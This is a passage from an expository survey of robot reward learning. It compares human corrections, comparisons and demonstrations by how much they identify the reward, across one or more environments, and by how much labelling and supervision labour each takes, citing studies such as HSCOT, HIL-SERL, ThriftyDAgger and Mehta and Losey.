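Corrections from a single start can still be enough to recover the true weights. *Learning from Human Directional Corrections* (Jin, Murphey and colleagues, 2020) does this with a teacher who gives only a direction, such as "go left". The robot assumes that a small step that way would be an improvement, so each correction again rules out a half-space. The robot always plans with weights from the middle of the remaining region, which ensures that each correction removes at least $1/r$ of its volume when there are $r$ unknown weights. This guaranteed the chosen accuracy within 55 corrections for a simulated pendulum with four weights, and within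 83 for a simulated arm with five. The learned weights approached the true ones in both simulations.

### With five queries, demonstrations lead

The ranking of feedback types changes when feedback is scarce. Larian and colleagues drew random sets of five queries of each type in the same gridworld and measured the size of the region each set left undetermined. Demonstrations left the smallest region, because one demonstration compares the best action with every alternative at each state it visits, while a comparison, a correction or an emergency stop supplies only one constraint.

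They then varied the budget from one query to 20, with 100 random samples per setting. Demonstrations narrowed the region to a thin wedge after one query and improved little after that. Comparisons left a wide wedge at first but nearly matched demonstrations by 15 to 20 queries. With corrections and emergency stops, the region levelled off at a larger volume, because repeated queries kept cutting it along similar directions.

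Larian and colleagues write that comparisons overtake demonstrations as the budget grows, but demonstrations had the smallest volume at every budget they measured, so the overtaking must happen after 20 queries. Comparisons could overtake sooner if the robot chose its questions well, since five comparisons that each halved the region would leave only about 3% of it. Jeon and colleagues let a robot choose which type of feedback to request, and found that demonstrations were the best choice early and comparisons were the best choice later.

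### A bonus that changes nothing

Suppose the arm can start from a left or a right dock, and the teacher cares about two things:

$$R(\xi) = w_1 \cdot (\text{clearance in cm}) + w_2 \cdot (1 \text{ if the arm starts on the left, otherwise } 0)$$

Suppose the true $w_2$ is 2.5 times $w_1$ and the available paths differ in clearance by whole centimetres. A correction compares two paths from the same dock, so the bonus cancels. From unlimited corrections, the robot learns only that $w_1$ is positive, which leaves half the disc. Comparisons can pair paths from different docks. The teacher prefers a path from the left dock to one from the right with 2 centimetres more clearance, but not to one with 3 centimetres more. The robot learns that $w_2$ is between two and three times $w_1$, which leaves 2.3% of the disc.

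The comparisons have removed over 95% of the remaining ambiguity, measured by volume. But the robot doesn't choose its dock, so under any weights in either region it takes the path with the most clearance from wherever it starts. The extra knowledge would matter only if someone later let the robot choose its dock.

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, treat this kind of ambiguity in general. Take any function $h$ that gives each state a number, and zero to states where the task is over. Then change the reward for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ as follows:

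$$r'(s,a,s') = r(s,a,s') + \gamma\, h(s') - h(s)$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. This is called *potential shaping*. When the robot adds up the rewards along a complete trajectory, each state's $h$ cancels except the first, so the total changes by $-h(s_0)$. For example, a designer might pay the robot a point for every centimetre it moves towards the goal and charge it a point for every centimetre it moves away. Without discounting, the net payment depends only on where the robot started. All trajectories from one start shift by the same amount, so corrections cannot detect the change, and neither can it alter the robot's best behaviour.

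If feedback is unlimited and actions have deterministic outcomes, comparisons, corrections or demonstrations alone are enough to identify the best path from each start, apart from ties, in the environment where the teacher gave the feedback. The differences in volume that rank the three can therefore matter only when the robot uses the reward in a different environment.

A robot that learns from few corrections can also end up with wrong weights and still move as desired. Jin and colleagues simulated the usual weight-update rule on the pendulum, using pushes of three sizes. With two of the sizes, the weights settled at wrong values, but the pendulum's motion came to match the desired motion. With the larger of these two, later pushes overshot and the motion got worse again.

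### What the ranking assumes

Larian and colleagues count a correction as one comparison with the original motion. Under the choice-set reading, the correction is also preferred to every push the teacher didn't make, so it would supply four constraints instead of one in the example with four possible pushes. This would bring corrections closer to demonstrations in the five-query test and might put them ahead of comparisons. It would not change the result for unlimited feedback, because the extra constraints are all between paths from the same start, and unlimited comparisons already include those constraints.

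The result also assumes that the teacher can compare any two trajectories and judges both by total reward. This assumption is most doubtful for pairs with different starts, which are the pairs that give comparisons their advantage. Suppose the arm takes the shortest possible path, 80 centimetres, from the far end of the desk in one run. In another, it takes a 50-centimetre path from the near end when 40 would have been enough. Both paths keep equally clear of the laptop. A teacher who dislikes long paths prefers the 50-centimetre path if they judge by total reward, but the 80-centimetre path if they judge by regret, because the arm could not have done better from the far end. A robot that wrongly assumes the teacher judges by total reward would conclude from the second choice that the teacher likes long paths.

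Corrections cannot cause that mistake, because the regret and summed-reward models agree on complete runs from the same start when outcomes are certain. The evidence that people's judgements fit regret better than summed reward is therefore a reason to doubt the extra constraints that comparisons provide, at least until the robot knows which of the two the teacher uses.

Errors are another problem, because one mistake can permanently rule out the true weights. A real teacher who answered enough questions would eventually contradict themselves and leave no feasible weights. Larian and colleagues name noisy human feedback as a direction for future work. They also assume that the robot already has the right features, and this assumption is as restrictive for comparisons as for corrections.

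### Why one environment is not enough

Even perfect feedback of every kind can leave ambiguity that matters if it all comes from one environment. Suppose a mug always stands beside the laptop, so that any path that is a centimetre farther from one is also a centimetre farther from the other. If only the laptop matters, the true weights on the two distances might be $(2, 0)$. The weights $(0, 2)$ and $(1, 1)$ give each path the same score as the true weights do, so no comparison, correction or demonstration can distinguish the three. Once someone moves the mug to the other side of the desk, the best path is different under each set of weights.

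Larian and colleagues prove a general version. Pairs of trajectories in an environment differ in their features, for example by being "one centimetre further from both objects". If a second environment makes possible a difference that is not a linear combination of those in the first, then some wrong reward function agrees with all feedback from the first environment but fails in the second. They construct this function by taking the part of the new difference that is perpendicular to all the old ones and adding a large enough multiple of it to the true weights. The theorem does not apply if the first environment already lets every feature vary independently.

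They also drew 200 random layouts of a two-by-three grid and, for each one, computed the region that would remain given all the optimal demonstrations. The test covered only demonstrations, and the region was a thin wedge for some layouts and much larger for others, so the layout mattered a great deal even with complete data.

Larian and colleagues developed HSCOT (Hierarchical Set Cover Optimal Teaching) to choose informative environments. It lists every distinct constraint that feedback in the training environments could provide, then repeatedly picks the environment that adds the most constraints not yet covered. Within the chosen environments, it picks individual pieces of feedback in the same way. The researchers compared HSCOT with random selection of the same number of queries, using 50 six-by-six grids and 50 layouts in which a simulated robot had to reach a goal without touching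 lava. They held out 10 layouts from each set to test the learned reward, and repeated the whole procedure 10 times.

With HSCOT, the robot had zero regret on the unseen grids whichever kind of feedback it received, meaning that it behaved as well as if it had known the true reward. On the unseen lava layouts its regret was close to zero. Random selection did worse in every case on the grids and left some regret throughout on the lava layouts. HSCOT also drew on fewer environments:

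| Average number of environments used | Grids, HSCOT | Grids, random | Lava, HSCOT | Lava, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 4.3 | 5.2 | 5.5 | 7.1 |
| Corrections | 6.9 | 7.7 | 6.9 | 7.0 |
| Comparisons | 6.3 | 7.2 | 7.5 | 7.9 |
| Emergency stops | 5.8 | 6.9 | 12.0 | 15.0 |

Comparisons had no practical advantage over corrections here, as both needed 6.9 environments on average across the two domains. In a separate breakdown of all 50 lava layouts, both had an average regret of 0.000, compared with 0.188 for emergency stops. Under random selection on the lava layouts, even emergency stops did better than comparisons. The stops clustered just before the robot entered lava, which was the worst mistake, while two randomly chosen trajectories seldom differed in whether they touched it.

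The teacher in these experiments was a program with access to the true reward and to how every training environment worked. A robot cannot run HSCOT itself because it doesn't have the true reward. *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) instead has the learner choose environments during training and request expert demonstrations in each. This made learning faster and the learned rewards more robust.

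Data from a second environment can also help separate the reward from shaping. According to *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026), expert behaviour in one environment identifies the reward only up to shaping, however much data the robot has. But *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a 2021 proof that behaviour in two environments identifies the reward up to a constant, if the effects of actions differ enough between them.

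Mixing kinds of feedback within one environment is a weaker remedy. Skalse and colleagues point out that most kinds leave similar ambiguities in a fixed environment, so combining them removes little ambiguity when data is unlimited. Mixing can still help when data is limited. In the experiments of *Mavrl* (2026), policies derived from rewards inferred jointly from several kinds of feedback performed better in changed environments than policies derived from rewards inferred from one kind.

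### What neither kind can settle

Neither error-free comparisons nor error-free corrections reveal the overall scale of the reward. Errors can reveal it, but only if the robot knows $\beta$. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) proves a similar limit for models that learn the noise level along with the reward. It resolves this by adding labels that compare each item with two fixed standards. For the cup, a teacher might say whether each path is acceptable and whether it is excellent. Jin and colleagues avoid the problem because their robot already knows the penalty for missing its goal, so the other weights can be measured against that penalty. A robot needs the scale to weigh one person's wishes against another's, but not to serve one person with one reward function.

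A teacher who makes errors can convey more than one who never does. Knox and colleagues give the example of a choice between a safe action worth 0 points and a gamble with equal chances of winning and losing, where a loss is worth -10 points. The robot should gamble if a win is worth 11 points, but not if it is worth 9. An infallible teacher who compares outcomes by total reward ranks the win first, the safe result second and the loss last in both cases, so even unlimited answers don't determine whether the robot should gamble. A teacher with a $\beta$ of 0.1 picks the win over the safe result 75% of the time if the win is worth 11 and 71% of the time if it is worth 9. Roughly 500 answers would be enough to distinguish the two cases. Corrections interpreted as comparisons have the same limitation.

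A constant added to the reward for every step can also go unnoticed. If people judge by summed reward, comparing clips of equal length won't reveal the constant, because it adds the same amount to both. It cancels in physical corrections too, because they change the robot's path but not its duration. But the constant can reverse the robot's behaviour when the robot controls how long the task lasts. For example, a robot that hurries to its goal when it loses a point per step will avoid reaching it if it gains a point per step instead. Comparing runs of different lengths would reveal the constant. If people judge by regret instead of summed reward, Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons identify the best behaviour in that environment, even when the answers contain no errors.

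Finally, no amount of feedback conveys a wish about a situation that never arises in training. Someone might mind an open cup near the laptop but not a closed one. If every cup in training is open, a reward that also penalises closed cups fits the feedback as well as one that penalises only open cups. Ngui and colleagues tested this preference by adding examples in which the robot carried a closed cup and the position of the arm made no difference. Even with these examples, a model whose inputs didn't record whether the cup was open learned to avoid the laptop in both cases. Two models with this information came close to zero error for the closed cup.

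## Labour, attention and scale

People teaching robots have much more to convey than they have time for. How much they can convey in an hour depends on how they spend it. A labeller spends it judging recordings, while a supervisor may spend most of it watching a robot that needs no correction.

### Five separate costs

| Cost | Comparison | Intervention and correction |
|---|---|---|
| Time per input | Seconds, to watch two clips and choose | Seconds or minutes of steering, plus the time to take over and hand back |
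| Skill | Recognising the better motion | Doing the task through the robot |
| Attention between inputs | None | Constant, unless something else raises an alarm |
| Robot time | Runs to record the clips, then practice on the learned reward | Live runs, at a pace a person can follow |
| Damage | The robot finishes its mistake before anyone sees it | The teacher may stop the mistake in time |

Labellers work from recorded clips, so they can do the job the next day, in another country and alongside dozens of others. A person who intervenes must be available at the right moment, while the robot is moving, and must be able to do the task through the controller. They don't have to be in the same room. In *Fleet-DAgger* (Hoque, Chen and colleagues, 2022), two people steered four real robot arms over the internet.

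Recordings also have drawbacks. Someone who sees the cup hit the laptop on video can't prevent the collision. Labellers who share the work may also want different things. If half of them care about the laptop and half care about the height, a reward function fitted to all their labels gives both a moderate weight, which matches none of the labellers' preferences.

### Nine hundred labels for a backflip

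In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed that comparisons could take little enough human time to be practical for training neural networks on complex tasks. Most of their labellers were contractors, who watched pairs of clips one to two seconds long and took 3–5 seconds per answer on average.

| Task | Labels | Human time |
|---|---|---|
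| Simulated robots, eight tasks | 700 per task | About 35–60 minutes per task |
| Backflip by a simulated one-legged robot | 900 | Under an hour |
| Atari video games, seven games | 5,500 per game | About 5 hours per game |

With 700 labels, the simulated robots did nearly as well as when they learned from the benchmark's own reward. Results on the Atari games were mixed, and with human labels the program never got past the first level of Qbert. The labels covered less than 1% of the training experience, because a reward network learned from them and scored the rest.

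No formula for a backflip existed, and few people could have demonstrated one by steering a single-legged robot. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* reports that teaching the backflip took "900 bits of feedback", but a label provides a full bit only if it is always correct and both answers were equally likely beforehand. Christiano and colleagues assume in their model of the labeller that 10% of answers are random. About half of those would be wrong, which leaves at most 0.71 bits per label, or about 640 bits in total. The researchers also labelled the backflip clips themselves, and they knew exactly what they were looking for.

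The teacher can put off labelling for a day, but cannot provide all the labels at the start. When Christiano and colleagues used only labels collected at the beginning of training, the reward network captured only part of what mattered. In the video game Pong, the program sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, so the same volley went on indefinitely. The teacher therefore has to keep labelling as the behaviour changes, but can do so less often over time. The researchers halved the rate of labelling each time the length of training doubled.

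The researchers also chose the clip length to save labour. A longer clip helped more than a shorter one, but less per frame. With very short clips, people spent most of their time working out what was going on, so the researchers used the shortest clips for which answering time grew in proportion to length.

At the US minimum wage, 5,000 labels cost about $36, compared with about $25 for a day of computing. That balance depends on training in simulation. Christiano and colleagues note that learning to play Atari games well takes thousands of hours of experience. A single robot arm working day and night would need six weeks to collect the first thousand. Robot time can therefore account for much of the cost of learning from comparisons on a real robot.

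### Fewer labels, and labels from a program

Later researchers tried to get more out of each label. Zhu and colleagues list several approaches, including reusing labels on altered copies of the data and exploring more efficiently. A method by Hejna and colleagues learns a reward function from many earlier tasks and adapts it to a new task with only a few labels. Choosing questions by information gain also aims to get more out of each label.

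Most of the evidence for these savings, however, comes from programs rather than people. Zhu and colleagues observe that most robotics research on comparisons saves money by using a programmed labeller, which has access to the true reward function and picks whichever clip scores higher. This is a fair test of whether an algorithm can recover a known reward, but it leaves out the teacher's difficulty in noticing, deciding and staying consistent. It also leaves out human errors, which can reveal how strongly a person prefers one clip.

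In their 2017 experiments, Christiano and colleagues used labels from both people and a program. On the simulated robots, human labels were 50 to 100 percent as useful as programmed ones. On many Atari games, 5,500 human labels did about as well as 3,300 programmed ones. Christiano and colleagues suggest that mistakes, uneven labelling rates and disagreement between contractors may explain the gap. People did better than the program at teaching a four-legged robot to walk, apparently because they had been told to prefer clips in which it stood upright.

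### Hours behind a supervised robot

Training from interventions usually involves real robots and real people, so the human labour it requires is easier to see. *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes a system called HIL-SERL. A person first spends about five minutes recording examples of success and failure, which are used to train a classifier to recognise a finished task. The person then gives 20–30 demonstrations and supervises the robot while it practises, correcting it with a hand-held controller. The robot learns from these corrections and from trial and error, with the classifier's output as its reward.

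Ten HIL-SERL policies learned with live corrections, on tasks such as inserting a memory card and fitting a timing belt. Each policy took one to six hours to train, for a total of 21.5 hours, and then succeeded in all 100 of its tests. HG-DAgger, with the same number of runs and similar amounts of correction, succeeded in 54% of tests on average across the same ten tasks. The share of time under human control fell to zero with HIL-SERL but did not fall steadily with HG-DAgger.

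Corrections made a large difference on the precise tasks. With 200 demonstrations but no corrections, the robot inserted the memory card 48% of the time and never fitted a car dashboard panel. Yet these corrections conveyed little about intent. The goal of getting the card into the slot was already known and built into the classifier, and the hours of supervision taught the robot how to achieve it.

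Newer systems start from a *vision-language-action model*, a large neural network that turns camera images and an instruction in words into robot motions. *π\*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes such a model from the company Physical Intelligence. To improve how it assembled cardboard boxes, the researchers ran two rounds of training, each with 600 trials in which the robot worked alone and 360 in which an operator could step in. The number of boxes it finished per hour doubled. If every supervised trial had lasted the ten minutes allowed in the tests, each round would have taken 60 hours of an operator's attention. Marking all 960 trials in a round as successes or failures, at ten seconds each, would have taken less than three hours.

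The same model improved at folding T-shirts and shorts without corrections. Two rounds of 300 trials, spread over four robots, raised its output by 50%, though people still had to judge the trials and reset the scene. Amin and colleagues argue that corrections help mainly with large mistakes and with finding new solutions. Taking over disrupts the robot's work, even experts correct inconsistently, and corrections cannot easily improve subtle qualities such as overall speed.

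These hours also depend on a much larger number spent on demonstrations, which for Amin and colleagues was tens of thousands at the outset. Xia, Yang and colleagues (2025) worked on a smaller scale in *Robotic Policy Learning via Human-assisted Action Preference Optimization*. They used 300 demonstrations to adapt an existing vision-language-action model to four simulated tasks, then collected 50 supervised runs per task.

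A robot that does useful work while it learns can offset some of the labour of supervising it. *Robot Learning on the Job* (2022) describes Sirius, a system in which a person watches a deployed robot and steps in when necessary so that the job gets done. Sirius then retrains the robot on the resulting data. The paper identifies the mental burden of monitoring as a problem for future work.

*ARMADA* (2025) uses automatic failure detection so that one person can supervise several robots. After two rounds of retraining, its rate of human intervention fell by 23.3 percentage points, compared with 8.8 for Sirius. However, ARMADA started from a higher rate because it rewinds the robot's motion after failures, so the larger fall does not by itself mean that it left people with less work than Sirius did.

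### Sharing one person among several robots

HG-DAgger requires the person to watch all the time. In *ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021), the robot instead asks for help when a situation is unfamiliar or when it estimates that it is unlikely to reach its goal. It measures unfamiliarity by how much the actions chosen by several copies of its policy differ. The person sets a budget, such as 1% of time steps, and the robot sets its thresholds so that roughly this share of situations triggers a request.

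They measure the supervisor's burden per run as

$$B = C\,(L + I)$$

where $C$ is the number of times the person has to take over, $L$ is the time lost in switching to the robot and back, and $I$ is the average length of an intervention. In a simulated task of threading a ring over a peg, ThriftyDAgger needed 0.88 takeovers per successful run and HG-DAgger needed 1.49. But ThriftyDAgger kept the person steering for 44 steps per run, compared with 20. By the formula, it is the lighter burden only if each switch costs more than about 38 steps. The formula leaves out the time spent watching, though, which is the main cost of HG-DAgger.

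Ten people each supervised three simulated robots. In conditions where the robots decided when to ask for help, participants played a card-matching game between requests. SafeDAgger and LazyDAgger are earlier methods in which the robot asks for help.

| Method | Who decides | Interventions | Robot tasks completed | Card pairs found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | Person | 10.6 | 5.1 | No game |
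| SafeDAgger | Robot | 22.1 | 3.0 | 17.7 |
| LazyDAgger | Robot | 10.0 | 5.1 | 20.9 |
| ThriftyDAgger | Robot | 7.9 | 9.2 | 33.0 |

The robots accomplished less when people gave them their full attention than when people played cards and responded to ThriftyDAgger's requests. Hoque and colleagues suspect that watching three robots at once is too hard. Even with ThriftyDAgger, people spent 51% of their time steering the three robots, so six such robots would take up all of it.

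Larger fleets also need a rule for whom to help first. Hoque and colleagues point out that Amazon, Waymo and Zoox already have remote operators who assist robots in difficulty. For *Fleet-DAgger* they defined the *return on human effort*, for $M$ people and $N$ robots, as the expected value of

$$\frac{M}{N}\cdot\frac{\text{total reward earned by the fleet}}{1 + \text{total time people spend helping}}$$

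Hoque and colleagues' best rule for assigning people to robots sends them first to robots that are stuck, then to robots that are unsure what to do, and then to robots at risk of getting stuck. Early in training, the rule leaves stuck robots where they are, because steering a working robot produces training data and resetting a stuck one does not. In simulations with 100 robots, this rule achieved up to 8.8 times the return of the alternatives. Hoque and colleagues also describe work by Swamy and colleagues, who learned a model of one person's preferences from how that person supervised four robots and used it to help the same person supervise twelve.

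When the robot decides when to ask for help, the teacher's timing and silence no longer convey intent, since silence shows only that the robot did not ask. ThriftyDAgger also estimates risk only as the chance that the robot will fail to reach its goal. An arm that reliably delivers the cup by a familiar path over the laptop will therefore never ask for help, so a person who would object to that path will never see the arm take it.

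### One paid hour

Suppose a paid teacher spends one hour comparing clips, at ten seconds per comparison. This is slower than in 2017 because a robot moving a cup across a desk takes longer to watch than the two-second clips used then. The teacher gives 360 labels. Each provides 0.53 bits, the earlier figure for evenly split questions and 90% accuracy, for a total of about 190 bits.

If the teacher watches one robot that needs help 10% of the time, and each correction takes 15 seconds, an hour contains 24 corrections, with six minutes of steering and 54 of watching. At the earlier figures of 0.64 and 2 bits per push, the corrections yield about 15 bits if the teacher is right 70% of the time and 48 if the teacher never errs. Each would have to convey about 8 bits to match the labels. The timing of corrections also carries some information. If the robot makes 120 attempts in the hour and the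 teacher's decision to step in or stay silent conveys half a bit about each, as in the shape-placing study, those decisions convey 60 bits in total. But they indicate whether an attempt was failing, not what the teacher disliked about it.

Sharing the teacher among several robots changes the result. Suppose an alarm calls the teacher to whichever robot needs help, and switching takes 15 seconds in total. By the burden formula, each correction now takes 30 seconds of the teacher's time, so the teacher can make at most 120 an hour, which would convey 77–240 bits. Five robots would need that many corrections. But they would often have to wait, because a teacher who is always busy has no spare time when two robots fail together.

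The figures change again as the policy improves and errors become rare:

| Share of time a robot needs help | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrections per hour from watching one robot | 24 | 2.4 | 0.24 |
| Labels per hour that compare an error with acceptable motion, if clips are random | 65 | 7 | 0.7 |
| Robots needed to keep one teacher fully occupied | 5 | 50 | 500 |

A person watching a single robot with the lowest error rate waits about four hours for each correction, and is likely to miss some errors through inattention. The labeller still gives 360 answers an hour, but almost all of them compare two acceptable motions. Those answers can convey taste, such as which of two safe paths looks better, but nothing about the errors.

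Once errors are rare, the value of both comparisons and corrections depends on having a separate way to find the errors. A detector that picks out suspicious moments could send the clips to a labeller or call an operator. The labeller has the advantage of not needing to be present. A robot with the lowest error rate makes about two mistakes in an eight-hour night, and a labeller can judge both the next morning, provided that neither caused damage.

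Measuring corrections only by the bits they convey about intent understates how useful they are for teaching skill. If the robot records the operator's actions ten times a second, a 15-second correction contains 150 actions from a situation the policy handles badly, and HIL-SERL's results show how much such data can matter. When human time is limited, comparisons are the better choice if the robot can already do the task and the question is how the teacher wants it done, while corrections are better if everyone agrees on the goal but the robot cannot reach it.

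Sometimes the teacher should do the task instead of teaching it. *Optimal Interactive Learning on the Job via Facility Location Planning* (Vats, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) assigns separate costs to teaching a skill, stating a preference and doing the job by hand. It treats teaching like opening a warehouse, which costs a lot once but then serves nearby customers cheaply. If a job takes a person five minutes and teaching it takes twelve, teaching saves time once there are three similar jobs to do. The planner also stops trying to teach skills that the robot repeatedly fails to learn. Compared with the best alternative, it reduced the total cost by 12–20% in simulation and by 23% on a real conveyor.

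### Labels and corrections from machines

Machines already do part of the judging. The classifier in HIL-SERL labels each attempt a success or a failure, and usually agrees with people more than 95% of the time. Amin and colleagues use a second neural network to label individual actions. They built it from a small vision-language model, which is trained on both images and text. The network predicts from images of the robot how many steps remain until success. Actions that improve on this prediction by enough are labelled good, and the rest bad. A 200-second trial contains 10,000 motor commands, so one human verdict on the trial becomes thousands of machine labels.

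The network's outputs still depend on what people labelled a success. In one test, Amin and colleagues counted a folded T-shirt as a success only if its collar was centred and faced up. After two rounds of 600 trials, with no corrections, the robot met this standard 97% of the time. The engineers also built in their own preference for speed by penalising the robot for every step it took. That reward does not reflect the preference of someone who would rather have delicate clothes handled slowly.

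Machines can also supply corrections. *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) replaces the human operator with automatic interventions. On five of six tasks, the robot reached a 100% success rate at least as quickly as with HIL-SERL, which started from 20 demonstrations. The interventions became rarer as the robot's behaviour approached the demonstration. Automatic interventions save a great deal of labour, but the information they convey about intent comes from the demonstration and the designers' rules for intervening.

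A vision-language model could also replace the labeller and choose between two videos of the cup. If its only inputs are the videos and the instruction "bring the coffee", its choice would be the same whoever the teacher was, so it conveys no information about how this teacher differs from anyone else.

Such an answer can still be useful as a first guess. If the model has learned from human writing that 70% of people would worry about the laptop, and 10% about each of the other three complaints, the robot starts with 1.36 bits of uncertainty instead of two, so teachers need to supply 0.64 fewer bits of information on average. But the guess is wrong for three teachers in ten, and more labels from the same model would only increase the robot's confidence in it.

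The teacher can change this by giving the model an instruction about what matters, such as "keep the cup well away from my laptop". The model can then apply the instruction to thousands of pairs overnight, and its labels express the part of the teacher's intent that the instruction states. The instruction doesn't specify how far "well away" is or how long a detour it justifies, so the model has to fill in both. To check the result, the teacher could label 100 of the same pairs in about 17 minutes and see whether their labels match the model's 90% of the time or only 70%.

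## Experiments that test both kinds of feedback side by side

To test comparisons against corrections, an experimenter has to match the two on the number of inputs, the teacher's time or the robot's time. This choice can determine which kind of feedback performs better.

Suppose an arm needs one correction in every run, and a run lasts 30 seconds including the correction. For a comparison, the teacher watches two recorded runs side by side at high speed and answers in ten seconds. As in earlier examples, the teacher picks the better path 90% of the time, so each comparison conveys 0.53 bits. The teacher makes the right push 70% of the time, so each correction conveys 0.64 bits.

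| What both kinds get | Comparisons | Corrections |
|---|---|---|
| Six inputs | 3.2 bits | 3.8 bits |
| Three minutes of the teacher's time | 9.5 bits | 3.8 bits |
| Six runs of the robot | 1.6 bits | 3.8 bits |

Corrections convey slightly more than comparisons for the same number of inputs and clearly more for the same robot time, but comparisons convey more than twice as much in the same three minutes. The last row also assumes that each recording appears in only one pair. Six recordings make 15 different pairs, so a robot that reuses recordings can learn more from the same runs.

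### Six inputs per method

Mehta and Losey compared types of feedback using the same number of inputs. In simulation, they trained their reward network on every combination of demonstrations, corrections and comparisons, with six inputs split evenly among the types used. The 15 simulated teachers knew the true reward function. They taught a robot arm to carry a cup close to a table in one task and to avoid passing over a laptop in the other.

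The robot had less regret after six corrections than after six comparisons. Mehta and Losey attribute the success of corrections to the timing of updates, since the robot retrains after each correction but receives all its demonstrations before the first update. This explains the gap between corrections and demonstrations, but the gap between corrections and comparisons is more likely due to how much training data each input provides. Six choices between two motions convey at most six bits, which is very little for a neural network learning from scratch. One correction gives the network many comparisons to train on, because the network also compares the correction with altered versions of it.

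The even mix of all three kinds of feedback did significantly better than any other. But including comparisons did not always help. Replacing three of the six corrections with comparisons made the result worse, while replacing four with two comparisons and two demonstrations made it better.

Mehta and Losey then tested the even mix with 15 people in three groups of five. One group taught a real robot arm to carry a cup close to the table, another to keep away from the user, and the third to scoop with a cup and pour. Each person taught their task using four methods, in varying order, and gave each method six inputs. Two of the other three methods learned from demonstrations and corrections, and the third learned from two demonstrations and four comparisons.

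The mixed method had significantly less regret than the three other methods on the task of keeping away from the user. On the other two tasks, it did clearly better than two of them, but not better than human-gated behaviour cloning, which copies the teacher's actions. People rated the mixed method the best learner, but they did not find it significantly easier to use and were no keener on giving several kinds of feedback.

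The study has no group that gave only corrections or only comparisons, so it cannot show how much either contributed. The methods also differed in how they learned. Teaching took about ten minutes with the mixed method and with behaviour cloning, and more than 15 with the other two. This difference in time may have influenced which methods people preferred.

Corrections are of little use until the robot can roughly do the task. Under two of the rival methods, participants could correct part of the robot's motion instead of demonstrating all of it, but after two demonstrations the robot was still so far from doing the task that they chose to keep demonstrating.

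### Ten thousand inputs from a program

Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, also matched the number of inputs, but with 10,000 of each kind. At ten seconds each, the comparisons would take a person 28 hours, and at 15 seconds each the corrections would take 42, so a program played the teacher. It gave six kinds of feedback:

- ratings of a segment from 1 to 10
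- comparisons of two segments
- demonstrations
- corrections
- descriptions, which give a score to a group of similar states and actions
- comparisons of two such groups

The ten environments were six simulated walking, running and swimming robots, a robot arm that sweeps an object into a hole, and three highway driving tasks. For each kind of feedback, the researchers trained a reward network and then a policy on the learned reward. They repeated this with five sets of feedback.

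Descriptions and comparisons of groups generally led to the best behaviour, though demonstrations did best for the swimming robot. In every environment, some other kind of feedback matched or beat ordinary comparisons. All kinds of feedback fell well short of the true reward function for the swimming robot and for a four-legged one.

The success of descriptions is less surprising given that the program computes each score from the true reward function, so 10,000 descriptions amount to a table of that function at 10,000 points. A person would have to assign a number to an average of many similar moments, and Metz and colleagues acknowledge that such feedback is hard to collect.

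The corrections are idealised too, because an expert policy restarts from the beginning of the segment and the program keeps the result only if it scores higher than the original. The people in *Q-OIL* were far less reliable. The reward network uses each correction only as a comparison with the original segment.

How closely a learned reward matched the true reward function was a poor predictor of how well the robot behaved. A simulated humanoid came close to expert performance with learned rewards that matched the true one poorly, while the four-legged robot did badly with rewards that matched it well. Rewards learned from corrections and demonstrations matched the true reward less closely than rewards learned from other feedback, because they reflect what the expert policy does rather than the reward itself.

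Metz and colleagues then added errors to the feedback by randomly changing the rewards behind it. The errors affected descriptions least. Ratings and comparisons lost more of their agreement with the true reward function than demonstrations did, so their lead over demonstrations narrowed. Moderate errors sometimes improved behaviour, especially with corrections. The researchers suggest that errors mostly affect pairs of nearly equal quality, so the network learns more from clear differences.

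That robustness may not extend to people. The simulation creates errors by swapping the labels, so the network learns to prefer the original motion to the expert's correction. A clumsy person instead supplies a worse motion, which the robot takes for a better one. Metz and colleagues also warn that their simulation may understate the errors of real labellers, who misclick and misunderstand.

With fewer inputs, comparisons lost less than ratings and descriptions did. This test was somewhat unfair to the other two, because the program had used the full data to set the rating scale and the groups.

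Averaging the rewards learned from all six kinds of feedback matched the best single kind for a running robot, but did no better than the average kind for a two-legged walker. In early trials with feedback on single steps, corrections were the worst kind on their own. Every combination that left out corrections did better than the kinds it combined.

### Letting the robot choose what to ask for

A fixed number of each kind of input is wasteful if one kind is useful early and another late. Callaghan (2023), in *Exploring Diverse Interaction Types for Human-in-the-Loop Robot Learning*, describes INQUIRE, a system that picks the kind of input afresh before each query. It can ask for a demonstration, a correction, a comparison or a simple verdict of good or bad. For each kind $i$, it finds the query with the highest expected information gain $G_i$, and then asks for the kind with the highest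 value of

$$\frac{G_i}{\log \lambda_i}$$

where $\lambda_i$ is what the query costs the teacher. Callaghan set the costs to 20 for a demonstration, 15 for a correction, 10 for a comparison and 5 for a verdict, as examples and not measurements.

INQUIRE divides information by the logarithm of cost, so a correction, which costs 50% more than a comparison, needs only 18% more information to be chosen. With the earlier values of 0.64 bits for a correction and 0.53 for a comparison, INQUIRE would ask for a correction, whereas a robot that divided by the cost itself would ask for a comparison. The choice also depends on the unit of cost. If the same costs were 7.5 and 5 in a different unit, INQUIRE would ask for a comparison.

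Callaghan tested INQUIRE with up to 20 queries on four simulated problems. The simplest was to estimate eight numbers directly, with no demonstrations allowed. When all kinds of query were treated as equally demanding, INQUIRE asked for corrections in the first 14 to 18 queries and comparisons after that. The other three problems were controlling a simple physical system, landing a spacecraft and arranging pizza toppings. In these, it asked for one demonstration and then almost entirely for comparisons. When some kinds of query were treated as more demanding than others, it asked for more verdicts.

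On average across the problems, robots using INQUIRE learned better than robots that used a single kind of input. The advantage was largest when every query had to start from the same situation, because a second demonstration there repeats the first. INQUIRE also beat DemPref, a method by Bıyık and colleagues that collects three demonstrations and then comparisons. That result does not show whether a flexible order is better, because the questions in this version of DemPref were selected by volume removal, the weaker of the two criteria described earlier.

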